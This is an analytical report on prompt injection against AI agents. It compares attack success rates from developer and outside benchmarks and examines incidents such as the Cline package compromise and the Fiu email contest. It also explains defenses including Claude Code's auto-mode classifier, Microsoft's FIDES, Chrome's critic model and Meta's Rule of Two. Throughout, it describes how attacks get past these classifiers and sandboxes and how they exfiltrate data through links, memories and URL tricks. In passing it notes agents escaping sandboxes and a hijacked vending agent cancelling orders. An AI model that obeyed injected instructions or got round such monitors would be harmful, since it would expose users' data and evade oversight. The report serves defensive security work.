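Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 faced different attacks, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't show that the models got worse. In the July test, Opus 4.8 failed in 81 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11 when both ran without outside safeguards. This is good evidence that changes to the model itself helped against these attacks.

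The zeros are harder to credit to training, because auto mode cut the failures of Opus 4.8 from 81 scenarios to 1. In this test, the older model with auto mode was about as safe as Opus 5. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would work.

It matters, too, where the attacks came from. In September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reported a version of the test with 110 scenarios, and explained that the testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but nobody had rewritten the attacks to get past auto mode. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.)

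### What a stronger attacker did to the coding results

To test agents that write code or operate a computer through its graphical interface, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario.

Results for graphical interfaces have improved a lot. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, repeated Shade-style attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in 7 of 14 scenarios and Opus 5 failed in 1 of 14.

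The coding results for Opus 5 are less reassuring:

| Test of Opus 5 with reasoning on | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
|---|---|---|
| July, original Shade | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| September, original Shade | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger Shade | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

The probes scan tool results for injections before the model acts on them. The stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90%, and it found a working attack in every scenario even with the probes on. Anyone who had read only the July card would have badly overestimated how well Opus 5 could resist a determined attacker.

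Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because Gray Swan optimized the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, since an attacker seldom knows exactly what the user will ask or which files the agent will read. But anyone can buy access to a popular coding agent, and many coding tasks are predictable, so an attacker could practice on fairly similar tasks.

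The smaller rise between the first two rows is probably a side effect of another safeguard. In September, Anthropic left on a system-level filter meant to stop people from using its models for hacking. When the filter flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. It answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 in the second row, and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1 in the same test.

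With the stronger attacker, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. All the successful attacks were on requests that the filter had diverted to Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the filter didn't choose requests at random, and it may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to work.

The September card also corrected earlier results after Gray Swan discovered that some tests labeled "without thinking" had left the models' reasoning on. In the graphical-interface test without safeguards, the July card reported a 0.39% attack success rate (ASR) for Opus 5 without reasoning. The corrected rate was 3.57%.

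### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark that several companies use. It built this with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers, using attacks from public contests that worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorized payments.

On an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate reached 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The newer benchmark estimates the chance of at least one success in up to 15 attempts. The table combines Anthropic's two cards with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

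| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | Attacks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1,130 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1,130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 1,130 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 1,804 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1,804 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% | 1,810 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% | 1,810 |

Newer models did better than their predecessors on the same version of the benchmark, which supports the view that training is working. But the attack success rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, when Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and turned on the filter that can pass requests to an older model. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes.

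Failures also cluster in certain scenarios. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, so the model must be much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Fable 5.1's weakness was mostly in graphical interfaces, where the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

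These are still static attacks, although people refined them during the contests, often against other models.

### OpenAI's training loop

OpenAI took a more continuous approach with its Atlas browser. The loop that OpenAI described in December 2025 works like this:

1. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
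3. The attacker uses the record to improve the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions that the model receives.
5. The attacker searches for weaknesses in the updated agent.

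The attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI gave every Atlas user a model trained this way, but it published no attack success rate for Atlas, so outsiders couldn't tell how much safer the browser had become.

OpenAI trained a later attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of an earlier contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

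GPT-Red could also attack a real system without full knowledge of how it worked. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of it. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker who can build a good enough simulation could do the same, which makes Anthropic's permissive tests a little more relevant.

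OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that the model became much more robust without losing capability or refusing more legitimate requests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the hostile instructions come from the user. Indirect injections succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against its successor, GPT-6 Astra, about one-eighteenth the rate.

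On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement from Sol to Astra was only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. One measure averages over single attempts and the other allows 15, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the smaller improvement. Training against GPT-Red may have prepared Astra better for GPT-Red's style of attack than for injections in general, though a threefold improvement on attacks that other people wrote is still progress.

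### Why rates from different developers can't be ranked

OpenAI reported a prompt injection score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5% for the bare Opus 4.8. VentureBeat pointed out that these numbers aren't comparable. OpenAI's score is the share of known attacks that the model resisted in one setting, while Anthropic's rate is the share of attempts that succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 gives 3.7%, which coincidentally is also the bare Opus 5's attack success rate in the browser test.

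Different tests can rank one company's models in opposite orders. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The order was reversed in the July Gray Swan results, where the attack success rates at 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

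A shared benchmark removes some of these problems but creates others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra protection. Any model that served as a target in the contests also faces attacks tailored to it, so Anthropic left such models out in September. The gap between Opus 5 at 2.0% and Sol at 20.0% probably reflects a real difference on these attacks, but a gap of a few points might not.

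Some developers have published no attack success rate to compare. Google DeepMind (2025) described training Gemini on automatically generated injections, which it said made attacks succeed less often without significantly hurting normal performance. But VentureBeat reported in 2026 that neither Google nor Meta gave a rate in their system cards. On the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from any company other than Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts.

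### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. Auto mode replaces those requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Suppose the agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation":

1. A probe scans the file before the agent sees it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning telling the agent to be suspicious and keep to the user's request.
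2. If the agent obeys the file anyway, it outputs a command to send the passwords. Reading files and editing the project need no further check, but a command like this goes to a classifier, which is another language model.
3. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the file or the agent's explanations, so neither can persuade it that sending the passwords is fine.
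4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it wants to block the command, it considers the case again with more careful reasoning.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

Hiding the file from the classifier makes the classifier harder to attack, but doesn't make it deterministic. Conseca uses the same reasoning when it hides the body of an email from the model that writes the policy. A hijacked agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads, and the classifier can misclassify them. The classifier also can't check whether the agent found a detail in a file or made it up.

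The second look in step 4 makes auto mode less annoying but slightly less safe. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, it raised the share that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. The complete classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

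Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

### Comparing auto mode with people

Before making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned a study of the human approval it would replace. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

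The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This pattern fits Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, where users approve 97% of requests.

Of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, people refused 6. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This weakens the case for designs that ask the user whenever the rules can't settle a question, at least if they ask often.

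The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. A more important limitation is that nobody chose the dangerous commands to fool auto mode. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What 720 failed attacks show

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. The attacks aimed at serious harms such as fraud and data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

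If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But if only the 72 scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker could succeed is about 4%.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode, because Anthropic's latest models averaged an attack success rate of only 0.09% with the safeguards off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of three models faced all 720. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test mainly shows that attacks developed on an older Claude model rarely worked on newer ones. This favors training, though an attacker who optimized against the newer models directly might have done much better.

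The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, ran with full access, and 5.83% of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a second model checks risky commands. The comparison left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested an attack that auto mode might miss. A software package could come with instructions that the agent must download model files with a particular tool before running the package's tests. The command would look like ordinary setup, but the tool would steal the user's data. To catch this, the classifier would need information about the tool's contents, which the command doesn't reveal. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher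 Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode using code hidden in a downloaded archive.

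## What outside tests and real incidents show

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, and developers choose which of their own results to publish. People without such ties have also attacked the same companies' models, with mixed results. Thousands of amateurs failed to extract a secret from one assistant, but one researcher bypassed Claude Code's auto mode less than two weeks after it became the default.

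### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and access to a file of secrets, then invited readers of the website Hacker News to extract the secrets by email. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. By the end of the month, the contest's web page, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), was offering a $1,000 prize.

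The defense relied almost entirely on the model. Fiu could send email, and only its written instructions prohibited it from doing so without its owner's approval. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the security instructions were just fifteen lines long and prohibited the model from revealing the secrets, running commands from an email or sending data out.

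Within three days, 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails. They posed as auditors, as an OpenClaw administrator and as Fiu writing from the future. None got the secrets, although Irarrázaval thought fake support tickets and false claims of authority came closer than blunt commands. Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that the total had reached 6,000 attempts by late June without a leak.

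If every email were an independent trial, zero successes in 6,000 would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%. But emails from the same person tend to be similar (one sender submitted 20 variations in four minutes). Treating each of the 2,000 people as a single trial raises the bound to about 0.15%, which is still very low.

Both bounds apply only to attackers like these, who mostly sent one message. To save money, Fiu didn't answer failed attempts, so participants had little feedback for revising their attacks. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

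Fiu also had unusually clear warning that it was being tested. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It also started skipping messages that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that receives one hostile email among forty ordinary ones would not have that volume as a clue.

Opus 4.6 did far worse in Anthropic's own test of graphical interfaces, where an automated attacker could keep trying. The tasks also differed, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. The contest is still good evidence that a strong model with simple instructions can resist the attacks most strangers would think of, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a skilled attacker who can practice.

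### A successful attack on auto mode

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that he had hijacked Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, in samples of five runs each. Samples this small give only a rough rate, since four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

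The attack worked repeatedly, which matters more than its exact success rate. Trajectory Labs had failed to beat auto mode, but it used attacks developed on an older model, while Rehberger worked on the current one.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic. By his paraphrase, the company answered that it offers auto mode for convenience, and that the "best-effort classifier" behind it doesn't guarantee security. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives a fuller version of the reply. Anthropic doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attack made up of steps that each look harmless, and it regards operating-system isolation and control of network traffic as the real boundary. (The Next Web attributes the point about the real boundary to Rehberger.)

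This position is much more modest than the one Anthropic's staff had taken in public. Before the August launch, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison's collection *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. If Rehberger relayed the reply accurately, Anthropic tells researchers to rely on isolation against determined attackers, even though it has published some of the best robustness results.

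Rehberger's result doesn't show that training against injections failed, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. Willison added this correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) after a reader pointed it out, and he calls the exploit a "confused environment attack" instead. A model that ignored every instruction in untrusted content could still have run the harmful code. A sandbox limits the damage regardless of why the agent ran the code.

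### A benchmark from a security vendor

In November 2026, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, published *FrontierBreach*, a comparison of 22 models. It starts with professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. An automated process then adds attacks modeled on ones the company's researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

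The table shows some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5". If this means that one success in five attempts counted as a successful attack, the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

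Security vendors benefit from alarming numbers, and developers from reassuring ones. PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than other benchmarks' attacks do, so they aren't typical. Even so, the five most resistant models withstood at least 90% of the test cases.

The benchmark also provides outside support for some of OpenAI's claims about training. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded about a third as often on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's attacks, which came from a different source, succeeded less than a quarter as often, so the improvement isn't limited to the style of attack that OpenAI trained against. But newer versions don't always do better. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 50.0% of the time on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

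The ranking of the leading models depends on the test. Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's attacks better than Astra did but scored slightly worse on FrontierBreach, where the confidence intervals overlap. A buyer could reasonably use these results to avoid Grok 4.5, but not to choose between Opus 5 and Astra.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a different approach. Instead of measuring how often attacks work, it examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and asks which security principles each product violated. Most attacks involved more than one:

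| Principle violated | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. Its descriptions of individual cases mention a few additional violations.

One case involved ChatGPT's "Memories" feature, which stores information about the user for later conversations. A hostile document or website could get the Mac app to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The paper classifies this as a failure of tamper resistance because untrusted text could change trusted storage. It was also a failure of information flow because private conversations could go to an unknown server. Blocking either step would have prevented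 the continuing theft, even if the model had treated the document as trustworthy.

The perfect score for information flow is not very informative because the principle is so broad. The paper's definition covers both leaking secrets and accepting instructions from an unknown source, so nearly any successful injection would violate it. The counts for the other principles are more informative, and the six violations of least privilege suggest that developers often gave agents access they didn't need.

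The cases aren't a representative sample of attacks. Ten of the eleven come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations, so they reflect what one very capable researcher chose to investigate and managed to break. The cases don't include failed attacks, so readers can't tell from them how often agents resist. They date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the attacks might fail against a model trained in 2026.

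The paper says that the principles could have prevented these attacks if developers had applied them. This is plausible, but nobody rebuilt the products with the proposed defenses and let an attacker try again. The paper also acknowledges that some of its remedies are incomplete. In one case, Microsoft's Copilot hid stolen data in a link that looked harmless. The paper suggests filtering such links and asking a person to approve access to sensitive data, but these defenses can't fully guarantee protection, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. In another case, a web page led an agent to run a harmful command on the user's computer. Requiring consent before the agent moves text from a browser to a command line would help, but it would restrict the agent and leave the user to judge which text is safe.

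### The Cline package compromise

The best-documented incident with actual victims involves Cline, which makes a popular coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to sort the bug reports and requests that people submit to its project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that any GitHub user could submit a report, and that Claude could run commands when it read one.

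Cline let this agent read the project's code but not change it, and gave it no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, as Willison (2026) points out in *Clinejection*. But the agent shared a storage cache with a separate process that had those credentials, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could reach them through the cache.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on February 9, then removed the vulnerable process within half an hour. But while replacing the credentials, the staff deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked showed no active credentials, but it didn't list the one they had missed.

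On February 17, somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw without asking for it. The altered package had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of affected machines may be different, since one machine can download a package more than once.

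The damage was mild. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low and notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. But the attacker could have included something much more harmful than OpenClaw in the release. *Incident 1680* lists the attacker as unknown and says only that they "reportedly" obtained the credential through prompt injection.

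Both sides can cite this incident. A more robust model might have ignored the hostile report, in which case the shared cache wouldn't have mattered. Even a completely hijacked agent couldn't have tampered with the cache this way without the ability to run commands. Cline had applied least privilege to the agent's own permissions but overlooked the shared cache. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes through a similar gap in a shared package service. Neither kind of defense would have made Cline answer Khan's report sooner or delete the right credential.

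The incident proves that this kind of attack can cause real harm, but we can't calculate an attack success rate from it, because nobody counts the hostile reports that similar agents read and ignored. Incident databases also omit thefts that no one notices.

### When the isolation fails

Rehberger and Anthropic both recommend isolation, but outsiders have repeatedly found holes in the isolation around Anthropic's products. The simplest kind is a gap in a permission list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier version of Claude Code that required user approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers. The software enforced its permission list correctly, but the developers had mistakenly exempted one command that could also leak data.

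Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar failure in Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use Anthropic's service to receive the user's files. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Approving a domain gave Cowork access to everything that could be done there, but Anthropic had thought of the list only as a set of safe destinations. It fixed the problem by checking whose account each request used, as well as the request's destination.

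Anthropic also received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project before asking the user whether to trust that project. The company says that well-established isolation software has held up across its products, and that a component it built itself failed in Cowork. This fits Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely, but it also means that a proven sandbox doesn't protect a developer from mistakes in the code around it.

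A sandbox's network controls can also fail. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, both since fixed. One could have let private data leave the sandbox for any server on the internet. The researcher who found them said this was the second time in five months that Anthropic had fixed such a flaw without announcing it publicly. Unannounced fixes make it even harder to estimate how often isolation fails.

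In July, the security company Manifold found that other browser extensions could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's mail, because the software didn't check whether the user had started the task. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the danger was greatest for people who had let the agent act without asking. Training the model to distrust web pages can't fix this, because the request arrives through a channel that the software treats as the user's.

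These examples show that a deterministic rule can fail in practice when it has an exception nobody examined or when another component provides a way around it. They don't show that Anthropic's isolation is worse than its competitors', because Anthropic publishes more about its failures than many companies do and its products attract skilled researchers.

Such gaps may still be easier to repair than a model's weaknesses. Also in July, Ayush Paul found that an attacker could learn a user's name, home city and employer through an exception to the rule limiting which web addresses Claude could open. Willison reports that Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception. That month, Håkon Måløy described hidden instructions that could spread from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, but no available measure protected against every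 attack of this kind.

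## How deployed products combine both kinds of defense

Outside researchers have found ways past both trained models and sandboxes. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta don't rely on either alone, and all four recommend several layers of defense. Their designs differ in which harms they block with ordinary code and which they leave to a model's judgment. Most of what follows comes from the vendors' own descriptions of how their products should work, which rarely include attack success rates.

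### Microsoft's three stages

In its 2025 account, Microsoft sorts its defenses into those that prevent an injection, those that detect one, and those that limit the damage when one succeeds:

| Stage | Defense | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Standing instructions that warn the model about injections | Probabilistic |
| Prevention | Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | Probabilistic |
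| Detection | Prompt Shields, a classifier | Probabilistic |
| Impact | Permissions and sensitivity labels that limit which files Copilot can use | Deterministic |
| Impact | Blocking known ways to leak data, such as image links | Deterministic |
| Impact | Asking the user to approve an action | Not classified |

Spotlighting can put random markers around an email, insert a special character between its words, or convert the text into an encoding such as base64. Each method helps the model tell where the untrusted text begins and ends, but the model can still follow instructions in it. Microsoft says that detecting injections deterministically is an open research problem, so all the defenses in the first two stages are probabilistic.

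The deterministic defenses block the consequences of an injection rather than the injection itself. After Johann Rehberger reported that attackers could steal data through image links, Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. This works for channels that somebody has thought of. Microsoft also describes a less obvious channel, in which an agent leaks one bit by calling or not calling a tool whose effects the attacker can see.

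User approval is hard to classify because the software always stops and asks, but nobody can guarantee that the user will answer correctly. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but only the user can send it. An injection could still change the draft, and the user would have to notice the change before sending the email.

### FIDES as an optional feature

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, its system for tracking labels on data, to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a believable report about a failed build on a Mac. In the report's footer, the attacker tells the agent to open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a public comment.

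1. The agent reads the report, which the software labels untrusted and public.
2. The model obeys the footer and opens `.env`. The software allows this but labels the contents private, so the session now counts as both untrusted and private.
3. The model asks to post the passwords. The developer has limited the comment tool to public data, so the software blocks the request.
4. If the model tries to change a project file instead, the software blocks that too, because the developer has barred the file-writing tool from running after the agent reads untrusted text.

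Code therefore prevents the leak and the file change even though the attacker has fooled the model, but it doesn't check whether the agent describes the bug correctly. If the developer lets the agent comment after reading a stranger's report, the model also determines the content of any comment that contains no private data.

These guarantees depend on correct labels. The May announcement says the software treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, while Microsoft's documentation says the default is untrusted and public. The documented default makes an unlabeled tool fail closed, as the documentation says, but only against untrusted text. A stranger's text couldn't trigger a file change. If the tool reads private files, however, the software will treat their contents as public, and the confidentiality rule won't stop the agent from posting them.

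Developers can also have the system ask the user for approval each time it would otherwise block an action. Microsoft's example uses this setting, so a careless user could still release the passwords.

FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, though that support doesn't yet cover every tool. The labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. For example, they can stop the agent from automatically sending a colleague a reply based on sales figures the colleague isn't allowed to see yet.

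### Google's design for Chrome

In Chrome's agent, a planning model reads web pages and chooses the next action. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The critic closely resembles the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode and is also probabilistic.

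Google's design also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, it keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser can withhold everything else, so the planning model never sees it. Code enforces the lists, but when the planning model tries to visit a new site, a version of the critic decides whether the site is relevant. If the critic wrongly approved a site, the code would let the agent use it.

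Some of the checks don't need a model's judgment. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome restricts it to known public addresses. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and it never gives the model direct access to saved passwords. The check on payments and messages is less certain. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and that Google is still working on accuracy.

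The first release had only a single list of sites, which the agent could both read and use. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's content in the same browser. A hostile page could display a frame from a sensitive site. If the user then asked the agent to summarize the page, an injection could make the agent include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker.

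Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this theft on ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers also found the preconditions for the theft in Chrome with Gemini and two other products, but an attacker would still need an injection that works on those agents. In these browsers, a rule that code used to enforce on its own now depends on how well the model resists injections.

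Businesses can add their own data rules. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Chrome's agents can't open data that the employee using them isn't authorized to open. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't protect data the employee can read.

### OpenAI's checks on outgoing data

OpenAI relies on training to stop most attacks on ChatGPT and uses a system called Safe Url to catch data being sent out when an attack succeeds. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the browser to an attacker's server.

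OpenAI instead keeps an index of exact addresses that a crawler has found on the public web, without access to anyone's conversations. Addresses in the index load automatically. For any other address, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. If an attacker gets the model to put the user's tax number in an address, that address shouldn't be in the index.

OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. Safe Url doesn't check whether a page is truthful or contains hostile instructions. Even the guarantee against leaks may have gaps, since OpenAI says only that public addresses are "much less likely" to contain private data. In principle, an attacker could publish a page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to find them, and have the agent open them in an order that spells out a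 password.

Lockdown Mode is stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as an optional setting for people such as executives who face a higher risk of attack. It turns off features including agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI offered the mode first to organizations, then began adding it to personal accounts in June.

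Willison (2026) welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he concluded from its existence that the default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. He also quoted OpenAI's statement on its help page that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response.

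### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the lethal trifecta to harms other than data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by making a booking, or communicate externally.

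Meta applies its Rule of Two to an email assistant. The developer could keep out untrusted input (A) by showing the assistant only mail from trusted senders, or remove access to private data (B) by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict external communication (C), the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. A task that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check.

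An agent may also switch pairs partway through a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. For example, if an agent reads public comments and edits a public web page, an attacker could post a comment that gets it to deface the page.

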